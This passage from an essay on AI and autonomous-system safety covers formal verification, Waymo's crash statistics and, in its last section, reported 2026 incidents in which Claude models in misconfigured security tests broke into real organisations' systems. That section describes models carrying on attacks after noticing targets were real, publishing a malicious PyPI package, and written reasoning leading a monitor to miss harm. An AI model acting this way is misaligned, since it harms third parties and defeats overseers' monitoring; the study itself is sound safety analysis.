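Dickson's objection about simulating bodies applies to the machine that judges any sequence. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was to check narrower questions. That is true of the machine with a list, but the 2024 paper contains both machines, and Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to design only molecules that are provably safe for humans. Dickson is therefore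 right about the machine that judges any sequence but too pessimistic about the one with a list, which would still be worth having because it would stop anyone from ordering a known pathogen.

Another of Dickson's objections applies to both. The proof is easy to share, but a customer or inspector who checks it still has to establish that the machine in front of them is the one it describes, with no hidden changes. The proponents suggest hardware that detects tampering and then erases the secret keys it needs to work. Dickson expects that inspectors would also have to examine the machine continually.

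### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* (t3n, 2024) described the original aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to check other AI systems before they acted in fields such as transport and energy. Gatekeepers were hypothetical at that time.

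The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding in April 2025 to develop guarantees for particular uses. One Oxford project concerns millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that would help balance the power grid by making local decisions. Companies had not adopted the learning methods for this because nobody could guarantee that the methods were safe, so the team set out to write rigorous specifications and test problems.

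Dalrymple later cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to software tools for modelling and proof.

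The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Between May and July 2026, the programme invited teams to build and verify security-critical software, offering each £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and invited another team to attack the software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*.

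The results on physical systems are early. ARIA highlights a project on supplying medicines, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising applications. The team is still working with companies to build and test the products.

ARIA gave other reasons for the changes, including urgency and the faster feedback that software provides, so this history doesn't confirm Dickson's argument. But it leaves his main question largely untested. Software is also the field where a world model is easiest to write, since people designed the processors and operating systems that surround a program. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, both before and after the programme ends in late 2027. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, she writes that the aim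 may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". In 1985, Smith recommended the same change of words for all proofs about programs.

### Proofs that AI agents write

The proponents' most successful prediction was that AI would make the verifier's proofs much easier to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro made it in 2023 and noted that people wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a checking program of about 300 lines can test whether a proof is valid.

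In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified much of the cryptography behind the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the steps. The agents first wrote a formal description of the processor, its memory and the Linux operating system's processes. They and the researchers then drafted specifications for Signal's cryptography and produced about 1.2 million lines in the proof language Lean to check the mathematics behind it. Another 5.3 million lines showed that the compiled program, the version a device runs, matches the specifications. The agents marked one per cent of the code for people to review.

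The project took four weeks. The proof of CompCert, a verified compiler, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' speed, because earlier verification by the Signal Foundation had helped them, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The proof covers only parts of the protocol, not the whole app. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could work for all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

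People still had to decide what to prove. According to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026), human researchers worked with AI models to turn Signal's security aims into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. This was a useful check, because a specification that ruled nothing out would have let the bugs through, but it can't show that the specifications would catch a kind of fault nobody has seen.

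AI has therefore made proving much easier, at least for this sort of software. Specification and modelling were already difficult, and they now account for more of the remaining work and risk. Ammann expects this to continue, writing that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases in a specification.

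Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help much with models until it was far more intelligent than people. The Signal project is partial evidence against this, because AI agents wrote the model of the processor. But a processor's manufacturer documents what each instruction should do, so reviewers can check the model against the documentation. No such documentation exists for a virus in a human body or for the people on a city street. Modellers have to use observation to learn how these behave and how often their model is wrong.

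## Waymo's driverless fleet: counting outcomes instead of proving them

A company can also test its cars without a model of the world by letting them drive, counting how often people get hurt, and comparing the result with human drivers. Nobody has to describe in advance what the cars might meet, because they are tested on real streets. A count of injuries measures the total directly, so it doesn't need the estimate for each source of harm that the inequality bounding the chance of harm required. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has a long enough record to test this approach. The record is strong evidence about injuries, but it gave no warning of several failures shared by cars across the fleet.

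### What miles without a death can show

Suppose a car has a chance r of killing someone in any given mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ

which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. After n miles without a death, we can reject any value of r that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The chance is exactly 5 per cent when rn is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So, with 95 per cent confidence,

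r < 3/n

For example, a car that has gone 300 miles without a breakdown probably breaks down less than once per 100 miles.

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

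This would show only that the cars are no worse than people, and demonstrating a modest improvement takes far more miles. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20 per cent lower than the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the lower one. But chance would often move the cars' count six or seven above or below 43, so 5 billion miles gives only a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference with 95 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80 per cent chance requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement is 5 per cent.

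They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that accurate measurement might have to wait until a great many driverless cars are on the road. This happened with Waymo, which built up its record by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence that would have helped justify the launch came after it.

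### What Waymo has counted

According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first three rows are approximate and are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

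| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
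| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

Waymo shows its 95 per cent confidence intervals only in charts, but we can approximate them from the counts by treating the human rate as exact. This gives a reduction in injury crashes of about 79 to 85 per cent. The interval for serious injuries is wider, about 85 to 99 per cent, because it is based on only about three crashes.

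The comparison depends on how accurate the human benchmark is. Waymo's researchers built it from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They also adjusted for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. They didn't adjust the figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes Waymo's results in those categories look worse than they are.

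The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars of recent model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims. The study was still under peer review when Waymo described it.

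Waymo has published its method and earlier results in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on only about three crashes in 7.14 million miles. A larger study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85 per cent fewer serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

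An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. The institute first estimated which of the crashes reported by driverless-car companies were serious enough for a police report. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68 per cent below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles.

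### Too few miles for deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it says its cars have not driven far enough to detect a difference. They have driven 271.3 million miles, only slightly short of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation applies only to a record with no deaths.

Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most about three were fatal. If none was, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If all three were, the limit is 2.9. Neither limit establishes an improvement over the national rate of 1.09, which is only a rough comparison because it counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways. Waymo's count may also be incomplete, because the company records a crash's severity as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time.

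Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant, but it relies on a model of the crashes, and counting real outcomes was supposed to remove the need for a model.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

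Nobody was hurt, so these cases do not appear in the crash statistics. But the lack of injuries gives little reassurance. If each pass carries the same independent risk of injury, then by the 3/n rule 19 harmless passes rule out only risks above about 15 per cent.

Waymo's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, trace the behaviour to a rule that the cars should avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A car yielding to a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on. This looks like an error of decision, since the car had stopped for the bus before the rule overrode the stop. Webster and colleagues used model checking to find a similar conflict between two Rules of the Air. Engineers who checked the requirement "never pass a school bus while believing its signals are active" might have found this one before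 any child was at risk.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB. It had finished installing a corrected version on 17 November, but the violations continued.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings. This time the car acted on wrong information from a person. After the Cruise accident, Koopman recommended that a car should not move until someone has established that the way is clear, but that safeguard depends on such answers being right.

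Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's claim to reporters that it performs better than human drivers around school buses may be right, but its published crash comparison does not measure this.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents in its first investigation happened after Waymo installed the correction. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

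### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and cars sat stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

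The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended the service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

Asking remote workers for confirmation is a sensible rule for each car, but the fleet can fail if too many cars ask at once. As an invented example, suppose that the workers can handle 40 requests a minute and that 1,000 cars normally send 20. If a power cut raises this to 100, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. After two minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another three minutes.

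Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said that federal regulators should require backup remote staff for such emergencies. Waymo could not have determined from its own evidence how many staff it needed, because it had collected that evidence on ordinary days, when the system was not under this load.

### Thousands of copies of one driver

Crash statistics usually treat failures as independent, but cars that run the same software can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are two fleets of 3,000 cars. In the first, each car independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that every car stalls, and otherwise none do. Both fleets average three stalls a day, but the first will almost never have more than a dozen cars stuck at once, while the second will occasionally block a city. Yet the more dangerous fleet has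 a 48 per cent chance of going two years without a stall.

For a shared failure, the n in the 3/n rule must be the number of separate occasions when it could have happened. Two years without a fleet-wide failure is 730 days, which shows only that such failures occur on fewer than 3 days in 730, or less often than about once every eight months. More cars on the road on those days add very little evidence, because they all repeat the same test.

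Two recalls in 2026 show how many cars can share a fault. On 20 April, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. This is again a fault in the response to a correct detection, so checking the decision rule could have revealed it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which were estimated to have the defect.

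In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. They had done so at least 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), and Waymo stopped using freeways while it worked on a fix. The published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it would not have included an injury in one of these zones.

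Traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 trapped dozens of Waymo's cars at once in San Francisco's Presidio. Nobody was hurt, but some cars ran out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports.

### New software and new cities

The 3/n rule has its own assumption φ, that future miles will resemble the miles already driven. A software update may make this false. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo traces the school-bus defect to software releases from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November. By that account, an update introduced the fault into a fleet that had already driven more than 100 million miles.

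Waymo combines miles from all its releases because each release alone has too few for firm conclusions. In the 11 weeks between those two releases, the cars would have driven about 22 million miles at the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA reported in 2025. If nobody had suffered a serious injury, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 0.14 per million miles, better than the human benchmark of 0.21. But if nobody had died, the upper limit for deaths would still be about 14 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the national rate. Reaching 275 million miles at that pace would take over two and a half years, and Waymo would have changed the software many times by then.

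The older miles still provide some evidence about the updated software, since most of the program may be unchanged. How much depends on what the update changed, which engineers have to determine by examining the software. Waymo says it tests each new release against acceptance criteria before deployment.

Starting in another city raises the same difficulty. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in three of its cities, but its records there vary widely in length.

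| City | Miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes expected at the human rate | Human rate per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo from 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Atlanta, the upper limit is above the human rate. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of no such crashes over that distance, so Atlanta's record alone does not show that Waymo's cars are safer there. The good results in other cities make that likely, but only if Atlanta's streets resemble theirs in the ways that affect crash risk.

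Some differences are obvious in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its data include no appreciable snowfall. If it expands to cities with snowy winters, the record will contain almost no evidence about winter driving there.

### Searching for unknown hazards

Some hazards arise even though every component works as designed. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers these hazards. It classifies situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the vehicle in the known hazardous situations and improve it until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown ones, for example by driving on varied roads or simulating random combinations of conditions, so that they can work on those too.

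The standard requires developers to set a criterion for acceptable risk and provide evidence that the vehicle meets it. They don't have to show that no unknown hazards remain, which nobody could do, but they do have to decide when they have searched enough for them.

One stopping rule applies the 3/n bound to discoveries of new hazards. If the developers can accept meeting one unknown hazard per 10 million miles, they stop after 30 million miles without finding a new one. But if they restart the count after every discovery, they may eventually go 30 million miles without a discovery by luck, so their confidence is lower than 95 per cent.

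Another rule uses an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The rate at which hazards of unseen kinds will appear is approximately

f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once in n miles. If many kinds have occurred only once, there are probably many more that have not occurred yet. Developers can continue searching until f₁/n falls below the rate they accept.

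Two imaginary fleets show why this matters. They start with the same total rate of hazards, and each drives 100 million miles.

| | A few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 10 | 1,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 10 million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Total rate at the start | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Kinds found | 10 | about 95 |
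| Kinds seen exactly once | 0 | about 90 |
| Estimated rate of unseen kinds | almost 0 | 0.9 per million miles |

If the developers correct every hazard they find, the fleet with common hazards becomes almost free of them. The other fleet still has nine tenths of its original danger after its developers correct 95 kinds of hazard. Developers can detect this difference from the number of kinds seen only once, but not from the total number of corrections.

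The estimate depends on how people classify hazards. Waymo's power cut and its Fourth of July jam each happened once, so they count as two kinds of hazard, each seen once. If both are classified as "too many cars stuck at the same time", they count as one kind seen twice, and the estimate falls. For shared failures, n again has to be a number of occasions rather than miles. The estimate also assumes that the software and surroundings stay the same during the search, but correcting a hazard changes the software.

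After the power cut, Koopman said that regulators should require some sort of proof that Waymo's cars will behave properly in an earthquake. Waymo cannot get that evidence from its mileage unless a strong earthquake has already struck while its cars were driving. Otherwise, it would have to simulate an earthquake or rehearse for one, and it would first have to decide what an earthquake does to a city's roads, signals and telephone network.

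## Claude models in misconfigured security tests, 2026: agents whose beliefs are not written down

The software in Uber's and Cruise's cars stored a class or a position for each object it tracked, so investigators could find out what the cars had taken the two pedestrians for. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, keeps no such record. It can write out reasoning before it acts, but a statement such as "this is a simulation" may not describe what drives its actions. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that several of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Researchers had to work out what the models believed before they could judge whether the models had chosen correctly given those beliefs.

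### One false assumption

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of them. Four of those six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, each at a different organisation.

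Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in released versions, since the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

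The safety of the tests therefore depended on the environmental assumption that nothing the model did could reach the outside world. This assumption was false and nothing checked it during the runs, as was also the case with the assumption in Tempe that the operator was attentive.

### Three responses to the same kind of evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. When it couldn't find the flag in the exercise, it discovered the real company online, broke in and extracted data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

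Claude Mythos 5 planned to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software. Early in the run, it wrote that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, though the certificates were genuine. It worked hard to open an account, even trying to obtain money for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security company's database. It believed that the scanners that had installed the package were scripted actors.

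After its target machine shut down, an unreleased research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that this internet was a replica, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it later found that the application was unrelated to the exercise.

| Model | Belief about the target, judging by its reasoning | Response |
|---|---|---|
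| Mythos 5 | Simulated, apart from brief doubts | False belief held, attack continued |
| Research model | Simulated, then real | Belief revised, attack stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Real | Belief revised, attack continued |

On this reading, Mythos 5 is "innocent" in Fisher, Dennis and Webster's sense, because its beliefs were wrong. Only Opus 4.7 seems to have caused harm knowingly. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It also noted, cautiously, that the newest of the three models had behaved best.

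Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of this. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Who has checked the account

Most of what is known comes from Anthropic. In its own post-mortem, described in CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular confirms that the internet access was unintentional and says that the models "mainly" believed they were in simulations. But Irregular built the environments, so it is not impartial, and its statement about the models' beliefs is the same kind of claim that Anthropic withdrew.

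Anthropic has not named the organisations, so reporters cannot easily ask them. The two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its reading of the most worrying case. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher who welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests in real time.

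The most thorough outside check is an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic agreed to give it access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research and is not part of this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

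Anthropic's September assessment corrects the July report on two points. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, so the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as serious. It also came to believe that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms that install new packages on purpose to examine them.

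### Nothing for a model checker to search

Fisher and Dennis's group could check an agent's beliefs and plans because programmers had written them down. A trained network consists of numbers adjusted during training. When it runs, it produces more numbers, called activations, but none of them is known to mean "the target is real". Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) write in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* that a hand-coded agent's intentions can be read from its code, but that intentions are not explicitly present in machine-learned agents.

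Engineers could instead try treating whatever the model writes in its reasoning as what it believes. They could then test the rule that the model never does serious harm while stating that the systems and people involved are real.

Anthropic later put Mythos 5 in simulated exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope, with an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour. The model took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of the runs. In 76 per cent of those harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it met there for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the infrastructure and the people were real, so it never broke the rule and would pass.

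The robot without a heat sensor passed its check in a similar way, by never forming the belief that would have counted against it. That robot's ignorance had nothing to do with its goals, but Mythos 5's goal of finishing the exercise, which came from training and the prompt, may have shaped what it wrote about its surroundings. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's division of labour works best if perception produces the beliefs and the beliefs then guide the choices. If goals also influence beliefs, engineers can't study the accuracy of the beliefs without studying the goals.

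### What the written reasoning is worth

To test for such an influence, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output that the model had received during the incident, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three pieces, about 1 per cent, that way in its reasoning. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the remaining 27 per cent.

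Some of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the incident had read that it had no internet access, and the copies had not. If a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation, then sees evidence 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and it should still think a simulation much more likely. An unbiased reasoner would count that evidence against the simulation, and more evidence of the same strength would soon change its mind, but Mythos 5 tended to treat signs of reality as signs of an elaborate simulation.

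The model's answers to questions also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The researchers paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of its answers. The figure had dropped to about 15 per cent by its 250th action and was near zero when it published the package, around the 1,400th, although signs that the internet was real had accumulated in between. When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

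In some cases the model admitted a small chance of harm, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic uses another Claude model to review transcripts for sabotage and reckless behaviour. This monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the research model's case, the monitor would have caught the incident, but probably only because the model had written down that it had done harm. Reviewing every run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught both cases, but it would also have raised more false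 alarms.

### Changing the evidence and watching the action

Researchers can also test a belief without relying on what the model writes about it. If a belief guides an action, changing the belief should change the action. Anthropic edited the transcripts to make the surroundings look more real or more fake, then let the models continue from that point many times.

The researchers replayed Mythos 5 from the moment when it was about to commit itself to the package. When they added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, much as before, so its doubts about the simulation had little effect on what it did. Only telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route,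 and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22 per cent of replays.

The model's own recent activity mattered more. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three more of its own turns followed the reminder.

For Opus 4.7, the belief that mattered was that it was authorised to access the system. When asked, it answered that the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it was authorised 75 per cent of the time.

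| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A domain record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

So the July classification of this model was incomplete. The model had corrected its belief about whether the company was real, but still held a false belief about whether it had permission. That makes it more like a careless contractor who never reads the contract than someone who knowingly does wrong. Questions about ownership or permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it did not. Engineers could require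 a model to answer these questions before it attacks anything, much as a car should check underneath itself before moving off after a collision.

The research model's decision to stop was unusual. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, the probability that it would still be attacking would be 0.945¹⁰, or about 57 per cent, after 100 actions and about 6 per cent after 500. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely. The newer Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14 per cent of replays from the same point, and most of the other models never stopped.

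The researchers also added an instruction that let the research model stop without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. With this option, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had no working option to stop. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort, but an error in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into another organisation's machine. A working way to give up might have prevented both incidents, and adding one doesn't require knowing what the models believed.

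These replays begin partway through a run, so a model may continue an attack mainly because the transcript already contains one. Other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could check only some of them by hand.

### Looking inside the network

If researchers could read beliefs directly from a network's activations, they would have something closer to the memory entries of an agent whose beliefs are written down. Anthropic tried two tools, one of which measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. While Mythos 5 was writing that its environment was simulated, this tool detected patterns associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar text, although the model wrote no such words.

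The other tool translates a model's activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. At 234 actions, Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the translation indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive because the second tool's output is sometimes made up and the first yields only scores for single words. Also, 81 per cent of those actions showed no such signal. To measure how often a belief-reading tool fails, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model believes, and no one knows this for a model whose reasoning goes back and forth about whether the internet is real. Even an accurate tool would show only that the network represents a fact somewhere, not whether the fact influences the model's choices.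 The replays test that influence better.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave the inside of the agent alone and ask whether it behaves as if it were trying to bring an event about. They describe the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that the designers of ACAS X used. A model checker then calculates three probabilities of the event: under the agent's actual policy (P), under the policy most likely to cause it (P_max), and under the policy least likely to (P_min). Two quantities follow:

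scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The scope is how much the agent could influence the event, and the quotient is how close the agent came to doing everything it could to cause the event. If both are above chosen thresholds, that is evidence that the agent intended the event. If the scope is high but the quotient is low, that is evidence that the agent did not intend it. A low scope supports no conclusion, because the agent had little choice. In that case, the method is to vary the scenario, for example by making the pedestrian visible earlier, and calculate both again.

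Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian, and the investigators' model covers only dry roads. The figures are invented.

| | Model without ice | Model with ice |
|---|---|---|
| P_min | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| P_max | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| P for this car | 0.81 | 0.895 |
| Scope of agency | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Intention quotient | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the model leaves out ice, the car looks as if it steered for the pedestrian, but once ice is included, hardly any policy could have avoided her, so the same behaviour does not show that the car aimed for her. The method was meant for agents that engineers could not verify beforehand, but it also needs a model of the surroundings that leaves out nothing important, and that requirement is what made verification difficult.

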